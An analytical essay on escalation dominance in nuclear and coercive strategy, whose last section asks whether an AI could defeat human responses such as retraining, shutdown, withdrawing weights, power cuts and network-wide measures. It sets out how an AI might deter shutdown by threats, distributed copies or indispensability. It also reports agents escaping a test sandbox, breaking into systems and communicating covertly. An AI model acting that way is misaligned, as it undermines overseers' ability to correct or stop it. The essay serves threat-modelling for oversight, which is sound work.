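Schelling concluded that a threat of limited war could be powerful even if the side making it didn't expect to win. The fighting would do some direct harm and also raise the risk of general war for both sides. Texas National Security Review's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, a set of essays on a book by the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes how Schelling applied this idea to NATO. In his view, if NATO used nuclear weapons in a regional war, the purpose would be to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy". It should therefore choose weapons and targets more for the signal they sent than for their effect on the battle.

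In 1984 Jervis used this reasoning to criticize American nuclear strategy. The United States was then trying to build forces that could deny the Soviet Union success at every level of a war. Jervis objected that this treated nuclear war like earlier wars, in which a side could protect its people by winning battles. Once each side can destroy the other whatever happens on the battlefield, a state may avoid a limited war it expects to win because it fears escalation, or fight one it expects to lose because its opponent fears escalation too. The outcome depends on how much risk each side will run, and an advantage at one level of fighting doesn't determine that.

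A stronger side that already loses little in fighting on the lower rungs can raise its critical risk only slightly by reducing those losses further. If the stronger side loses c in the fighting whether or not a disaster follows, it will stand firm as long as p is less than (V − c)/(V + R). With V at 10, R at 100 and c at 1, as in the original three-round contest, this limit is 9/110, or about 8.2 per cent. If its forces were so good that it lost nothing in the fighting, the limit would rise only to 9.1 per cent. Any rung with a higher risk than that is undominated, even if the stronger side would win every engagement on it. Battlefield losses matter more when they are large compared with the prize. At c = 5, for example, the limit falls to 4.5 per cent.

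Jervis argued in a later comment on the political effects of nuclear weapons that neither superpower could win an all-out war, because neither could protect itself in one. He thought that as historians learned more about the Cuban missile crisis, it looked more like a compromise than an American victory, because Kennedy wasn't willing to push the Soviets as hard as possible.

Unequal stakes make the problem worse for a strong state protecting somebody else. Fitzsimmons (2017), in *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*, points out that Chinese leaders might believe their regime's survival depended on winning a war over Taiwan, while American interests there are more abstract. Fitzsimmons also asks whether the United States would risk "trading Virginia Beach for Vilnius". A strong state in this position may be close to the third row of the table. Fitzsimmons adds that a side convinced of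 its own dominance is more likely to underestimate its opponent's determination.

### How superiority can still count

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig accepts that nuclear crises are contests in risk-taking but thinks the side with more nuclear weapons has an advantage. A state with a superior arsenal can destroy more of its enemy's weapons before they are used, so it would suffer less in a nuclear war. That war would still be terrible for it, but its smaller R gives it a higher critical risk. Statistical tests of this claim have produced conflicting results.

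The dispute is largely about how much superiority reduces R. If it cuts R from 100 to 90, the critical risk rises only from 9.1 to 10 per cent, and a modest difference in stakes would outweigh that. If it cuts R to 20, as in the second row of the table, Kroenig is right about who wins. Jervis in effect argues that no realistic arsenal would reduce R that far against an opponent whose weapons could survive a first strike.

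Missile defences work in the same way. Powell concluded in 2003 that they would make a hostile state with a small nuclear arsenal more likely to back down in a crisis with the United States, but only modestly so unless the defences were very good. They would also probably make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely. A defence that cut the loss from 100 to 50 would raise the critical risk to about 17 per cent, and a government willing to run more risk will press harder. It would do so knowingly, not because it was overconfident in the defences.

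In these arguments, the amount of military force does not affect the risk that the two sides run. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, dropped that assumption. In his version, a challenger chooses how much force to use. More force improves its chance of winning if events stay under control, but also makes it more likely that they get out of control.

The following numbers illustrate that trade-off, with the stake again worth 10. The challenger's average payoff is the stake multiplied by its chance of winning and by the chance of no disaster, minus the expected loss from a disaster.

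| Force used | Chance of winning if no disaster | Risk of disaster | Payoff if R = 100 | Payoff if R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | 40% | 1% | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Limited offensive | 70% | 3% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Full invasion | 90% | 8% | 0.3 | 6.7 |

A challenger that would lose 100 chooses the limited offensive, although it has the forces to invade. If it would lose only 20, it invades.

The defender can respond by raising the risk further. According to *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012), the Saltzman Institute's summary of Powell's lecture on the model, a challenger facing a more resolute defender uses little enough force to keep the crisis stable, so that the defender can't raise the risk beyond what the challenger will tolerate. In the illustration, a challenger that would lose 100 will tolerate a risk of up to 3.8 per cent for the raid and 6.5 per cent for the limited offensive.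 Suppose the defender could push the risk to 12 per cent during an offensive, but only to 3 per cent during a raid, because a raid gives it fewer opportunities to let the crisis escalate out of control. The defender could then force the challenger to abandon an offensive but not a raid, so the challenger raids.

Powell finds that shared risk holds the stronger party back from using all its strength, as Schelling and Jervis expected, but that military strength still matters because a party that can win with a small force needs to run less risk. He also finds that when using more force raises the risk more steeply, conflict becomes less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at low ones. A weaker party that relies on the risk of disaster may therefore be safe from invasion but still lose territory a little at a time.

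*Threading the Needle* (2025) applies the same trade-off to threats of conventional force against nuclear-armed states. It argues that such a threat needs a limited option that can succeed on the battlefield without crossing the escalation thresholds the challenger wants to respect. On this view, the right limited option helps a strong state more than a larger army does.

Powell assumes that more force always means more risk. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, disagrees. The longer a war lasts, the more time there is for a false alarm or a misread map, and evenly matched armies tend to fight for longer. In Schram's model, if one side's chance of winning a conventional war is w, the probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

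n / (n + α/(w(1 − w))),

where n measures how accident-prone the situation is and α how quickly wars end by conventional means. If α is twice n, the probability is 11 per cent when the sides are evenly matched. It falls to 4 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and to 0.5 per cent when it has a 99 per cent chance. An overwhelmingly strong party can therefore win before the weaker one has had much time to rock the boat. Schram thinks that this may help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so forcefully, when a theory of restraint would have predicted more caution.

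Which model fits better depends on whether the danger comes mainly from how long the fighting lasts or from how violent it is. Schram limits the model to disputes that don't threaten either state's existence, and allows that a massive opening attack might itself raise the risk. A state about to lose its nuclear weapons might well use them, so a quick victory is probably safest for the stronger side when the stakes are small.

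### What the weaker party needs

First, the disaster has to hurt the stronger party. As R approaches 0, V/(V + R) approaches 1, so a party that would lose nothing in the disaster will accept any risk of it. An AI that could come through a human catastrophe unharmed would likewise accept any risk of one.

A threat of shared disaster also deters only if giving way reduces the risk. Schelling's box stops when the enemy complies, but some dangers continue whatever a party does. If the probability of disaster is p either way, standing firm brings (1 − p)V − pR and giving way brings −pR. The loss R cancels out because it is in both amounts, so standing firm is better however terrible the disaster would be. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar effect in a race to build artificial general intelligence, where the winner takes almost everything and a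 failure by either competitor ruins both. A competitor that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, so raising the size of the possible catastrophe doesn't slow the race. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the danger is large enough.

The stronger party must be able to see the risk, and the risk must be real. A bluff might work for a while, but an opponent that suspects one will wait to see what happens. This makes the method dangerous, because the most convincing way to prove the risk is real is to let the situation get out of control.

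Finally, the weaker party has to be able to bear the risk itself. To win a contest of nerves, it needs a higher critical risk than its opponent, which means the stake must matter more to it, relative to what it could lose. Schram shows how shared risk can weaken a defender's will to fight. Suppose a defender has a prize of 10 to protect, a possible nuclear loss of 100 and conventional losses of 20 per unit of time, and that α is 1. With no nuclear risk, it will fight if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of winning. If the nuclear risk, n, is 0.2, it needs a 75 per cent chance, which a weaker party is unlikely to have. Schram expects this problem mainly where neither side values the prize very highly. When both value it highly, as NATO and the Soviet Union valued West Germany, the added risk is more likely to help the defender by making the challenger reconsider.

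Even a party that meets all these conditions can't rely on the method indefinitely. If it runs a 5 per cent risk of disaster in each of ten crises, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40 per cent.

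## Has escalation dominance worked in real conflicts?

Stronger states sometimes get their way by threatening to escalate, but less often than their strength would suggest. Little of the evidence bears directly on escalation dominance, because nobody can observe what each side would have gained or lost on rungs it never reached. Researchers have instead compared warhead counts and military budgets with the outcomes of crises, but a state can lead on both measures and still be deterred by the damage it would suffer on a single rung.

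### Do states with more nuclear weapons win crises?

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested his argument that a larger nuclear arsenal lets a state run more risk in a crisis and so makes it more likely to win. In 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises, he found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win, even after he accounted for conventional forces and the fact that states choose which crises to enter. He also found some evidence that political stakes affect the outcome.

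Two other political scientists, Sechser and Fuhrmann, objected that the pairings came from only 20 crises and that the superior side won just 10 of them. They compared this to a coin flip, but their own list of the crises doesn't support that, because most of the other ten had no winner.

| Outcome | Number of crises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The superior side won | 10 | Cuba 1962, Kargil 1999 |
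| Nobody won | 8 | Berlin deadline 1958, Able Archer 1983 |
| Only the inferior side won | 2 | Berlin Wall 1961, Angola 1975 |

Superiority goes with winning in this list, but it is hard to tell whether it caused the wins. The United States was among the winners in seven of the ten, and it had many advantages besides its warheads. Twenty crises are too few to reliably separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of the warheads. The coding of a single crisis can also matter. The database Kroenig used lists the Sino-Soviet border war of 1969 as a stalemate, but he counted it as a Soviet victory.

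Sechser and Fuhrmann also pointed out that many of the wins were successes for deterrence. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, China held military exercises and the United States sent an aircraft carrier. Kroenig counted this as an American victory, presumably because China didn't attack Taiwan. The outcome might show that American forces can protect the status quo, but it is weak evidence on whether they can make an opponent give something up.

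Warhead totals may be a poor measure of nuclear superiority. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* describes a re-analysis by Logan, who noted that the United States had 11,232 strategic warheads in one year but had loaded barely half of them on missiles or aircraft. When Logan reworked Kroenig's models, nuclear superiority no longer had a significant effect on who won.

### Do nuclear weapons make demands more effective?

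In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. States use compellent threats to make an opponent change the status quo, for example by withdrawing its troops, and deterrent threats to keep an opponent from changing it. Nuclear states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time and other states more than 30 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann still found no advantage for nuclear states after controlling for other factors and possible selection effects.

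Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing things, and that using them as punishment has serious consequences for the attacker. Pakistan would gain little by making part of Kashmir uninhabitable, and if it destroyed New Delhi to get Kashmir, it would face sanctions, isolation and perhaps invasion. It has also lived without the disputed territory for decades, so India has reason to doubt that Pakistan would accept those consequences to get it. In the terms used earlier, V is usually too small for the threat to be credible.

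Kroenig (2013) replied that something must be wrong with the data. In the main results, success had no significant relationship with either side's nuclear weapons, the conventional balance or the stakes. The only consistent predictor was whether the challenger had made a show of force. Some additional results suggested that militarily weaker states made more successful threats. Kroenig took this as a reason to distrust Sechser's coding of the cases.

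Even if the data are sound, this pattern could arise because strong states can ask for more. Suppose a weak state demands fishing rights worth 2 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while a strong one demands a province worth 10 and succeeds 36 per cent of the time. The strong state fails more often but gains three times as much on average, 3.6 against 1.2. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that power is useless. The same argument weakens Sechser and Fuhrmann's conclusion, since nuclear states may also make larger demands.

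States also choose which crises to enter. If one side would clearly win at every rung, the other should give way before a crisis begins, so the crises that do occur will tend to be ones in which both sides thought they had a chance. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps have neglected this. They argue that when states have had the chance to stay out of a crisis, those that remain are well matched, and their arsenals don't predict the winner. But when a threat takes its target by surprise, nuclear capabilities should affect the outcome, because the target hasn't already taken the nuclear balance into account. They examined every case of nuclear compellence since 1945 and found support for both claims, with detailed studies of American threats against Japan in 1945 and Soviet threats against China in 1969.

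This explains the conflicting results better than a simple error by either side would. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that different crises work in different ways, so a researcher's choice of cases, models and coding rules can easily change the answer. The statistics are weak evidence that nuclear superiority helps a state defend what it has, and weaker evidence that it helps the state take what it wants. They can't show how often a dominant state got its way without a crisis.

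### Why do weak states refuse?

Strong states make most of the demands, and their targets often refuse. *Militarized Compellent Threats* (Sechser, 2011) is an early analysis of the data behind the dispute with Kroenig. The data cover 210 episodes, and the target complied in full in 87 of them.

| Who made the threat | Episodes | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| A state that outspent its target on its military | 163 | 36.2% |
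| A state that did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| A nuclear state facing a non-nuclear one | 33 | 18.2% |
| A state without that advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| A state that made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| A state that did not | 48 | 12.5% |

These are raw comparisons, and Sechser warned that they can't replace an analysis that accounts for several factors. They also count a threat as successful only if the target complied voluntarily. In 1990 Saddam Hussein rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait, so the threat failed, even though a coalition then drove his army out. Escalation dominance is supposed to make the weaker side yield without a fight, so a war that the stronger side wins is evidence that it had the capability but failed to coerce.

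*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) suggests that a challenger's strength can make its threats fail. A weak state that gives in may become known for it, which invites more demands. The challenger can make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return. But a powerful challenger is more likely to underestimate how much its target worries about reputation, and so to offer too little.

Sechser illustrates this with the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939, which the Finns refused. *A Bargaining Theory* describes months of negotiation in which each side tried to get as much as it could without pushing the other past its breaking point. The Soviet Union attacked in November, and in March 1940 Finland gave up more territory than Moscow had first demanded. But Finland kept its independence, so the outcome doesn't show whether refusing was a mistake.

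Debs finds the reputation argument plausible but thinks its link to unequal power is weak, because any state, strong or weak, might learn from a concession and ask for more. Sechser's model makes power matter by assuming that the two sides disagree about whether they will meet again, and that the weaker side thinks another meeting is more likely. Debs sees no obvious reason for that assumption. In older models of reputation, the stronger party usually worries more about its reputation because it deals with many opponents. During the Cold War, for example, American leaders feared that losing one country to communism would endanger their other allies.

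Debs's objection is good, but the practical problem remains. A threat works only if the target expects to be better off complying, so the target must believe both that defiance will bring harm and that compliance will prevent it. The more easily the stronger side could win a war, the harder it is to trust its promise not to start one. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and rebels with NATO support overthrew and killed him in 2011. When the American national security adviser John Bolton proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, Kim Jong Un had an obvious reason to decline. A state that could win at every level of escalation can therefore still fail to coerce an opponent that expects to lose everything whether or not it complies.

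### What did RAND find in its cases?

The US Air Force asked RAND to study escalation after a series of war games, including one in 2004, in which conflicts escalated in ways that surprised both the players and the people running the games. Some leaders had concluded that the United States, with forces no other state could match, could control escalation through dominance. RAND examined historical cases and found that escalation dominance was hard to achieve against a committed opponent, even for a vastly stronger side. The opponent usually escalated in return, dragged out the conflict or looked for advantages of its own.

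The cases of irregular warfare, in which a state fights insurgents or militias, are especially discouraging. The state had far superior conventional forces in every case, and most states tried to use them to gain dominance. They often won impressive tactical victories but seldom got much closer to their political aims. Conventional force worked best when armies used it mainly to protect the population, while escalation helped the insurgents where armies emphasised offensives.

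When one side achieved escalation dominance, it had usually found a weakness that the other couldn't protect and couldn't bear to have exploited. In RAND's example, much weaker opponents gained it over American forces because the United States was reluctant to take casualties in conflicts where it had little at stake. This fits RAND's definition, which doesn't require the dominant side to have the larger army.

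RAND thought the United States might well achieve escalation dominance over a state with limited conventional forces and no nuclear weapons, but advised against attempting it with an opponent that had even a few nuclear weapons. Dominance is therefore easiest to achieve where uncontrolled escalation is least worrying. *Threading the Needle* likewise predicts that nuclear powers will have few chances to coerce one another with conventional forces, because the limits that keep a war from turning nuclear also make it harder to win. A target can tighten those limits by adopting plans to use nuclear weapons early.

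Fitzsimmons raised five objections to making escalation dominance the aim of American strategy: unequal stakes, a shrinking conventional lead, poor information in a crisis, new technologies and the provocation it would cause in peacetime. The problem of unequal stakes, which he illustrated with Taiwan, fits RAND's cases best, because the United States was usually far from home and up against people fighting for their own country.

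As America's lead shrinks, its superiority becomes less obvious and therefore less of a deterrent. By 2017 China and Russia had built forces that could threaten American ships and aircraft near Chinese and Russian borders. Either country might hope to seize some territory before the United States could respond with its full strength. The danger is greater because leaders in a crisis have to decide under stress, with incomplete or conflicting intelligence. A side that expects to lose in the long run may gamble on a brief opportunity.

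New technologies make it harder to rank the rungs of the escalation ladder. Fitzsimmons asked where a reversible Chinese attack on American military satellites would belong, and whether a Russian cyberattack on the American electrical grid would be more or less serious than missile strikes on European bases. If the two sides would rank these attacks differently, they don't agree on which rung is next, so neither can be sure that it dominates that rung.

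Finally, Fitzsimmons warned that an official policy of dominance could frighten rivals into building more weapons and unsettle allies. This is the least certain of his five objections, and he conceded that America's rivals act for many reasons besides American statements. Some of his other objections, such as poor information, would apply to any strategy for managing escalation. They are stronger arguments against relying on dominance than against having good options at several levels, which Fitzsimmons recommended.

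### How can anyone tell who had dominance?

Escalation dominance can't explain why a side won a conflict if the win is the only evidence that it had dominance. RAND's claim about American casualties risks this circular reasoning. If an analyst's only evidence that American leaders were unwilling to bear casualties is that they withdrew, the analyst can't use that unwillingness to explain the withdrawal. Opinion polls or private statements from before the withdrawal would be better evidence.

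A fair test of escalation dominance has to use judgements people made before they knew the result, and these have often been poor. Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities when it invaded in February 2022, and Debs notes that most analysts expected a quick Russian victory. The attack on Kyiv failed, and two years later the war was still going on. Anyone who had inferred Russian dominance from the balance of forces would have been wrong. Deciding afterwards that Ukraine must have had some kind of dominance would be just as unhelpful.

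It is more useful to ask beforehand whether the weaker side has an undominated rung, a level of escalation at which it can do more harm to an opponent who persists than the prize is worth to that opponent. An analyst can then name the rung, estimate the damage and later check whether the estimate was right. Three recent conflicts show how hard this can be.

### Israel and Hezbollah, 2024

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement backed by Iran, began firing at northern Israel on 8 October 2023 in support of Hamas. It said it would stop when the war in Gaza did. About 60,000 Israelis left their homes near the border, and for almost a year the two sides exchanged fire without starting a full-scale war.

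Hezbollah appeared able to escalate to a level that Israel did not dominate. Common estimates put its arsenal at between 120,000 and 200,000 rockets and missiles. A study at Israel's Reichman University, written before the Hamas attack of October 2023, warned that Hezbollah could fire 2,500 to 3,000 a day in a war, enough to overwhelm Israel's air defences. If so, the harm to Israel from a full-scale war might have outweighed the benefit of returning its northern residents to their homes.

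Israel escalated in September 2024. On 17 September it detonated explosives it had hidden in thousands of Hezbollah members' pagers, and their walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Israeli aircraft then bombed launchers and weapons stores, and on 27 September they killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. Ground troops crossed the border a few days later. Hezbollah kept firing, but on 24 November, one of its heaviest days, it launched about 250 projectiles, less than a tenth of the daily number in the Reichman study. It accepted a ceasefire that took effect on 27 November, while the war in Gaza continued.

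Israel destroyed many of Hezbollah's weapons and killed or injured many of the people who would have used them, and so seems to have skipped the stage of escalation that should have deterred it. Hezbollah may also have held back some of its missiles because it or Iran feared what Israel would do next. We can't tell from the small number of launches alone how far Hezbollah was unable to fire more and how far it was unwilling.

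This is probably the best recent example of a stronger side gaining dominance through escalation. It fits RAND's finding that dominance usually comes from exploiting a weakness, in this case Hezbollah's communications. But the weakness was secret, so few outsiders could have predicted the outcome. A careful analyst using public estimates in August 2024 would probably have concluded that Israel did not have dominance. The secrecy also meant that Israel's advantage couldn't deter Hezbollah before Israel used it.

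### The United States and China, 2025

In the spring of 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other until the new American duties reached 145 per cent and the Chinese ones 125 per cent. Early in the dispute, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, compared China to a poker player holding a pair of twos, because it sold far more to the United States than it bought. Adam Posen, the president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, replied in *Foreign Affairs* that Beijing had escalation dominance.

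Posen argued that China would lose sales, which would hurt, but it could partly replace them by selling elsewhere or spending more at home. The United States would lose goods that it could not quickly make or buy from anyone else. Bessent thought the country with the trade surplus had more to lose, but Posen thought its surplus showed how much the other country depended on it.

The most important goods were rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply. On 4 April it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals, and within weeks manufacturers were running short. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week in May. That month the two governments agreed to cut the new tariffs to 30 and 10 per cent for 90 days.

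China and the United States repeated the pattern in the autumn. China announced much broader export controls in October, and President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. At the end of the month, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the new controls, while the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to many more Chinese companies.

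Posen's forecast was much more accurate than Bessent's. China could clearly escalate to a point where continuing would hurt the United States more than it was willing to accept, and Washington retreated from its highest tariffs. But this isn't enough to show that Beijing had escalation dominance. The United States could also hurt China, for example by restricting chip-design software and aircraft engine parts, and it kept tariffs well above their level at the start of the year. By RAND's definition neither side was dominant, because each could still damage industries the other relied on.

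The advantage that existed in 2025 may also be gone by 2035. Other countries can open mines and refineries, although this takes years, and China can learn to make the chips and software that it now buys.

### The war on Iran, 2026

Iran was much weaker than the United States and Israel when they attacked it on 28 February 2026. In the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israeli aircraft had operated over the country with little opposition, and American bombers had struck its nuclear sites. The attackers could expect to win at the conventional levels of escalation.

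Iran's best chance of finding a rung its opponents didn't dominate was horizontal escalation. About a fifth of the oil the world uses normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow channel along Iran's coast. Iran can close the strait without defeating a navy, by convincing shipowners and insurers that a few ships will be hit. It had threatened to do this many times but had not done so in June 2025, and a closure would also endanger its own exports.

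This time, attacks and threats stopped most of the traffic within days. Iran also fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Oil rose above 100 dollars a barrel, which raised costs for countries that had taken no part in the war. In April the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire mediated by Pakistan, with the Islamic Republic still in power.

Iran therefore kept a form of pressure that heavy bombing had not removed by the time of the ceasefire. That does not show that the pressure harmed the United States more than its war aims were worth. If it did, American leaders should not have attacked, according to the model with full information. They may have doubted that Iran would close the strait, in which case Iran's threat was capable but not credible, and carrying it out came too late to deter the attack. They may have expected to win before the closure did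 much harm, which resembles the early optimism about Ukraine. They may also have thought their aims were worth the harm, in which case Iran had no undominated rung.

The political scientist Robert Pape has long argued that bombing rarely forces governments to make large concessions. It can instead lead to what he calls an "escalation trap," in which the bombs hit their targets but don't produce the political result, so the attacker must either do more or accept that it has failed. The weaker side gains by widening the war and making it last. This fits the opening weeks of the war well, since Iran spread the fighting across the Gulf and destroying its forces did not quickly make its government accept terms.

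These events are weaker evidence of foresight than they look, though, because Iran had been threatening the strait for decades and many people expected it to act on the threat. Pape's more distinctive idea is that tactical success leads the attacker to escalate further. The April ceasefire counts somewhat against that as a general rule, since the United States stopped short of a full-scale invasion. "Temptation" is a better word than "trap" for a situation a government can leave after several weeks, unless the fighting resumes at a higher level for the reasons Pape gives.

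The strait's value to Iran also depends on how long Iran can keep ships away. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have pipelines that bypass it, but they can't carry everything, and importers can draw on reserves for a time. Iran also needs the strait for its own trade. A closure that does great harm in its first month could become less useful if buyers adapt faster than Iran does, so the same rung might favour Iran in a short contest and its opponents in a long one.

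## Could an AI outbid every response that human institutions hold?

Human institutions could respond to a misbehaving AI in many ways, from retraining it to shutting down much of the internet. To have escalation dominance, an AI would have to make every one of these responses a losing choice. It wouldn't need an army to do this, because a response is a losing choice if it doesn't work or if the people who would have to order it can't do without the AI.

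### The human ladder

The ladder below starts with the responses that are usually least disruptive for humans. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

| Rung | Who controls it | What the AI loses | What humans lose | The AI can make it not worth using if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction and retraining | The developer | The goals or habits behind the misconduct | Staff time and computing power | Retraining doesn't change how it behaves when it matters |
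| Restricted access | The developer and the companies using the AI | Tools, data and accounts | The work it did with them | People can't manage without that work |
| Shutdown of running copies | The developer and cloud companies | Whatever it was doing at the time | Some services, for a while | Other copies carry on elsewhere |
| Withdrawal of the model | The developer, or a regulator that can compel it | Every authorised copy | Revenue, and a service that customers rely on | Someone else has the weights |
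| Cutting off chips and power | Chip makers, data-centre owners and electricity companies | The means to run and grow | Everything else that uses the same chips and power | It has its own supplies or is spread among many owners |
| State action against facilities | Police, courts and armed forces | Hardware that may take years to replace | Property, possibly lives and, abroad, perhaps peace | Enough of its hardware is out of the state's reach |
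| Network-wide measures | Governments, if network operators cooperate | Contact between its copies, and perhaps many of the copies | Banking, communications and possibly electricity | It can endure the disruption better than people can |

Let H be the harm that a response would prevent if it worked, s the chance that it works, C what it costs humans, and T the harm that the AI would do in return. Humans should use the response when

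sH > C + T.

Suppose that shutting down an AI has a 90 per cent chance of preventing 100 units of harm, but would itself cause 5 units. The AI could make the shutdown a losing choice by threatening to do more than 85 units of harm in return, by cutting the chance of success below 5 per cent, or by becoming so useful that losing it would cause more than 90 units of harm. An AI can become that useful without threatening anybody. For example, a hospital that can't run its wards without an AI will hesitate to turn it off.

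An AI's usefulness protects it less as it becomes more dangerous. If the AI could do 10,000 units of harm, a response with only a 5 per cent chance of working would be worth using even if it did up to 500 units of harm. An AI that plainly threatened everyone would therefore have to make human responses fail, or make them almost as destructive as the AI.

### What a developer can do alone

The developer controls most of the four lowest rungs as long as nobody else has the weights, but it has no single off switch. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so companies are building several partial controls instead, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). For example, Salesforce's MuleSoft makes a tool that blocks the credentials needed by an AI agent, which is an AI that carries out tasks by itself. An operator can use the tool on a single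 request, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account.

OpenAI had to use several of the lower rungs in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test runs. It later quarantined the weights of the main model involved and paused some of its training, as *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August. OpenAI's largest planned run of that kind of training was still on hold at the end of that month.

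These measures delayed OpenAI's research at significant cost, but the agents had no way to punish the company for stopping them. In the terms above, C was large and T was about zero. This is weak evidence about what a more determined AI could do, because the agents wanted test answers and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they tried to deter anyone.

An earlier response had failed. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded and knocked out a service they were using, security staff opened an incident, and the company soon rebuilt the service. The people in charge didn't realise that the agents had been communicating through it, so the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back online. OpenAI had the power to stop them all along, but it chose too mild a response because it misunderstood the problem.

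Mild measures can still be very effective. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, it found the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. It eventually wants shutdown in severe cases to be fully automatic. Such rules make OpenAI more likely to use the powers it already has, because nobody has to decide on a hunch to interrupt expensive work. But they help only if the alert goes off. Axios reports that when Anthropic, another AI developer, tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, the system missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

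Withdrawing a model fails if someone else has the weights. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions built around FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. At first the participants had some leverage over its developer, but they lost it when the organisers introduced an equally capable competitor with few safety constraints and open weights, which anyone could download. The competitor didn't have to do anything to prevent its own withdrawal, because its developer had already released the weights. Theft could have the same effect, which is one reason Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, want governments to strengthen the security that protects model weights.

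### Chips, power and force

An electricity company can cut off a data centre without understanding the model running there. This makes a power cut more dependable than retraining, provided people know which data centre the model is in. But a power cut also stops everything else running in the building. If the AI shares its computers with a bank's payment system, the bank's customers may be unable to make payments.

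Chips could have a built-in off switch. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass the licence. Countries would also have to agree to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip. Otherwise, an AI that a government switched off at home could keep running abroad.

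Institutions could go beyond these measures and use force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out a ladder of actions that one state could take against another's AI project, rising from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then to physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. The ladder was designed for states deterring other states. A government that wants to keep its data centre may well give way when a rival threatens to bomb it, but an AI with copies in ten other buildings has less reason to. The same actions could still be used against an AI, because they would damage the hardware whoever was using it.

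Politics may protect an AI better than physical defences do. In RAND's European exercises, the state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance. A data centre in a foreign country is even harder to act against. If the host government wants the AI to keep running, an attack on the building is an attack on that country, and the AI is protected by an army it doesn't command.

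### The responses that would hurt everyone

Vermeer (2025), a scientist at RAND, asked in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* what the United States could do about a rogue AI (one acting outside human control) that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He considered three measures that might have global reach and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice.

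The most drastic response is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. At full strength, a pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could ruin small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth, and many large data centres may be as well shielded. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

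The number of weapons is also a problem. One explosion gives a field of at least three quarters of the maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 explosions,

with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. Fewer would do if the AI ran in a few known places. In that case, though, Vermeer thinks that other measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, would probably be better.

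Even if the pulses worked, they could leave humans worse off. They would probably badly damage electricity grids. If the AI could recover from backups or had shielded robots, humans would have wrecked the computers and communications they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. C is therefore enormous even if the AI does nothing in return.

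Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very harmful, because banking, traffic control and much else depend on it. The companies that run its backbone could make nearly all of it unreachable by withdrawing the routes that other networks use. The American government could order this alone only if it controlled almost all of those companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. It might find it easier to disable the domain name system, which turns names like example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the system's root servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Other computers store copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Vermeer doubts that losing the system would stop a capable AI, since it is people who need the names.

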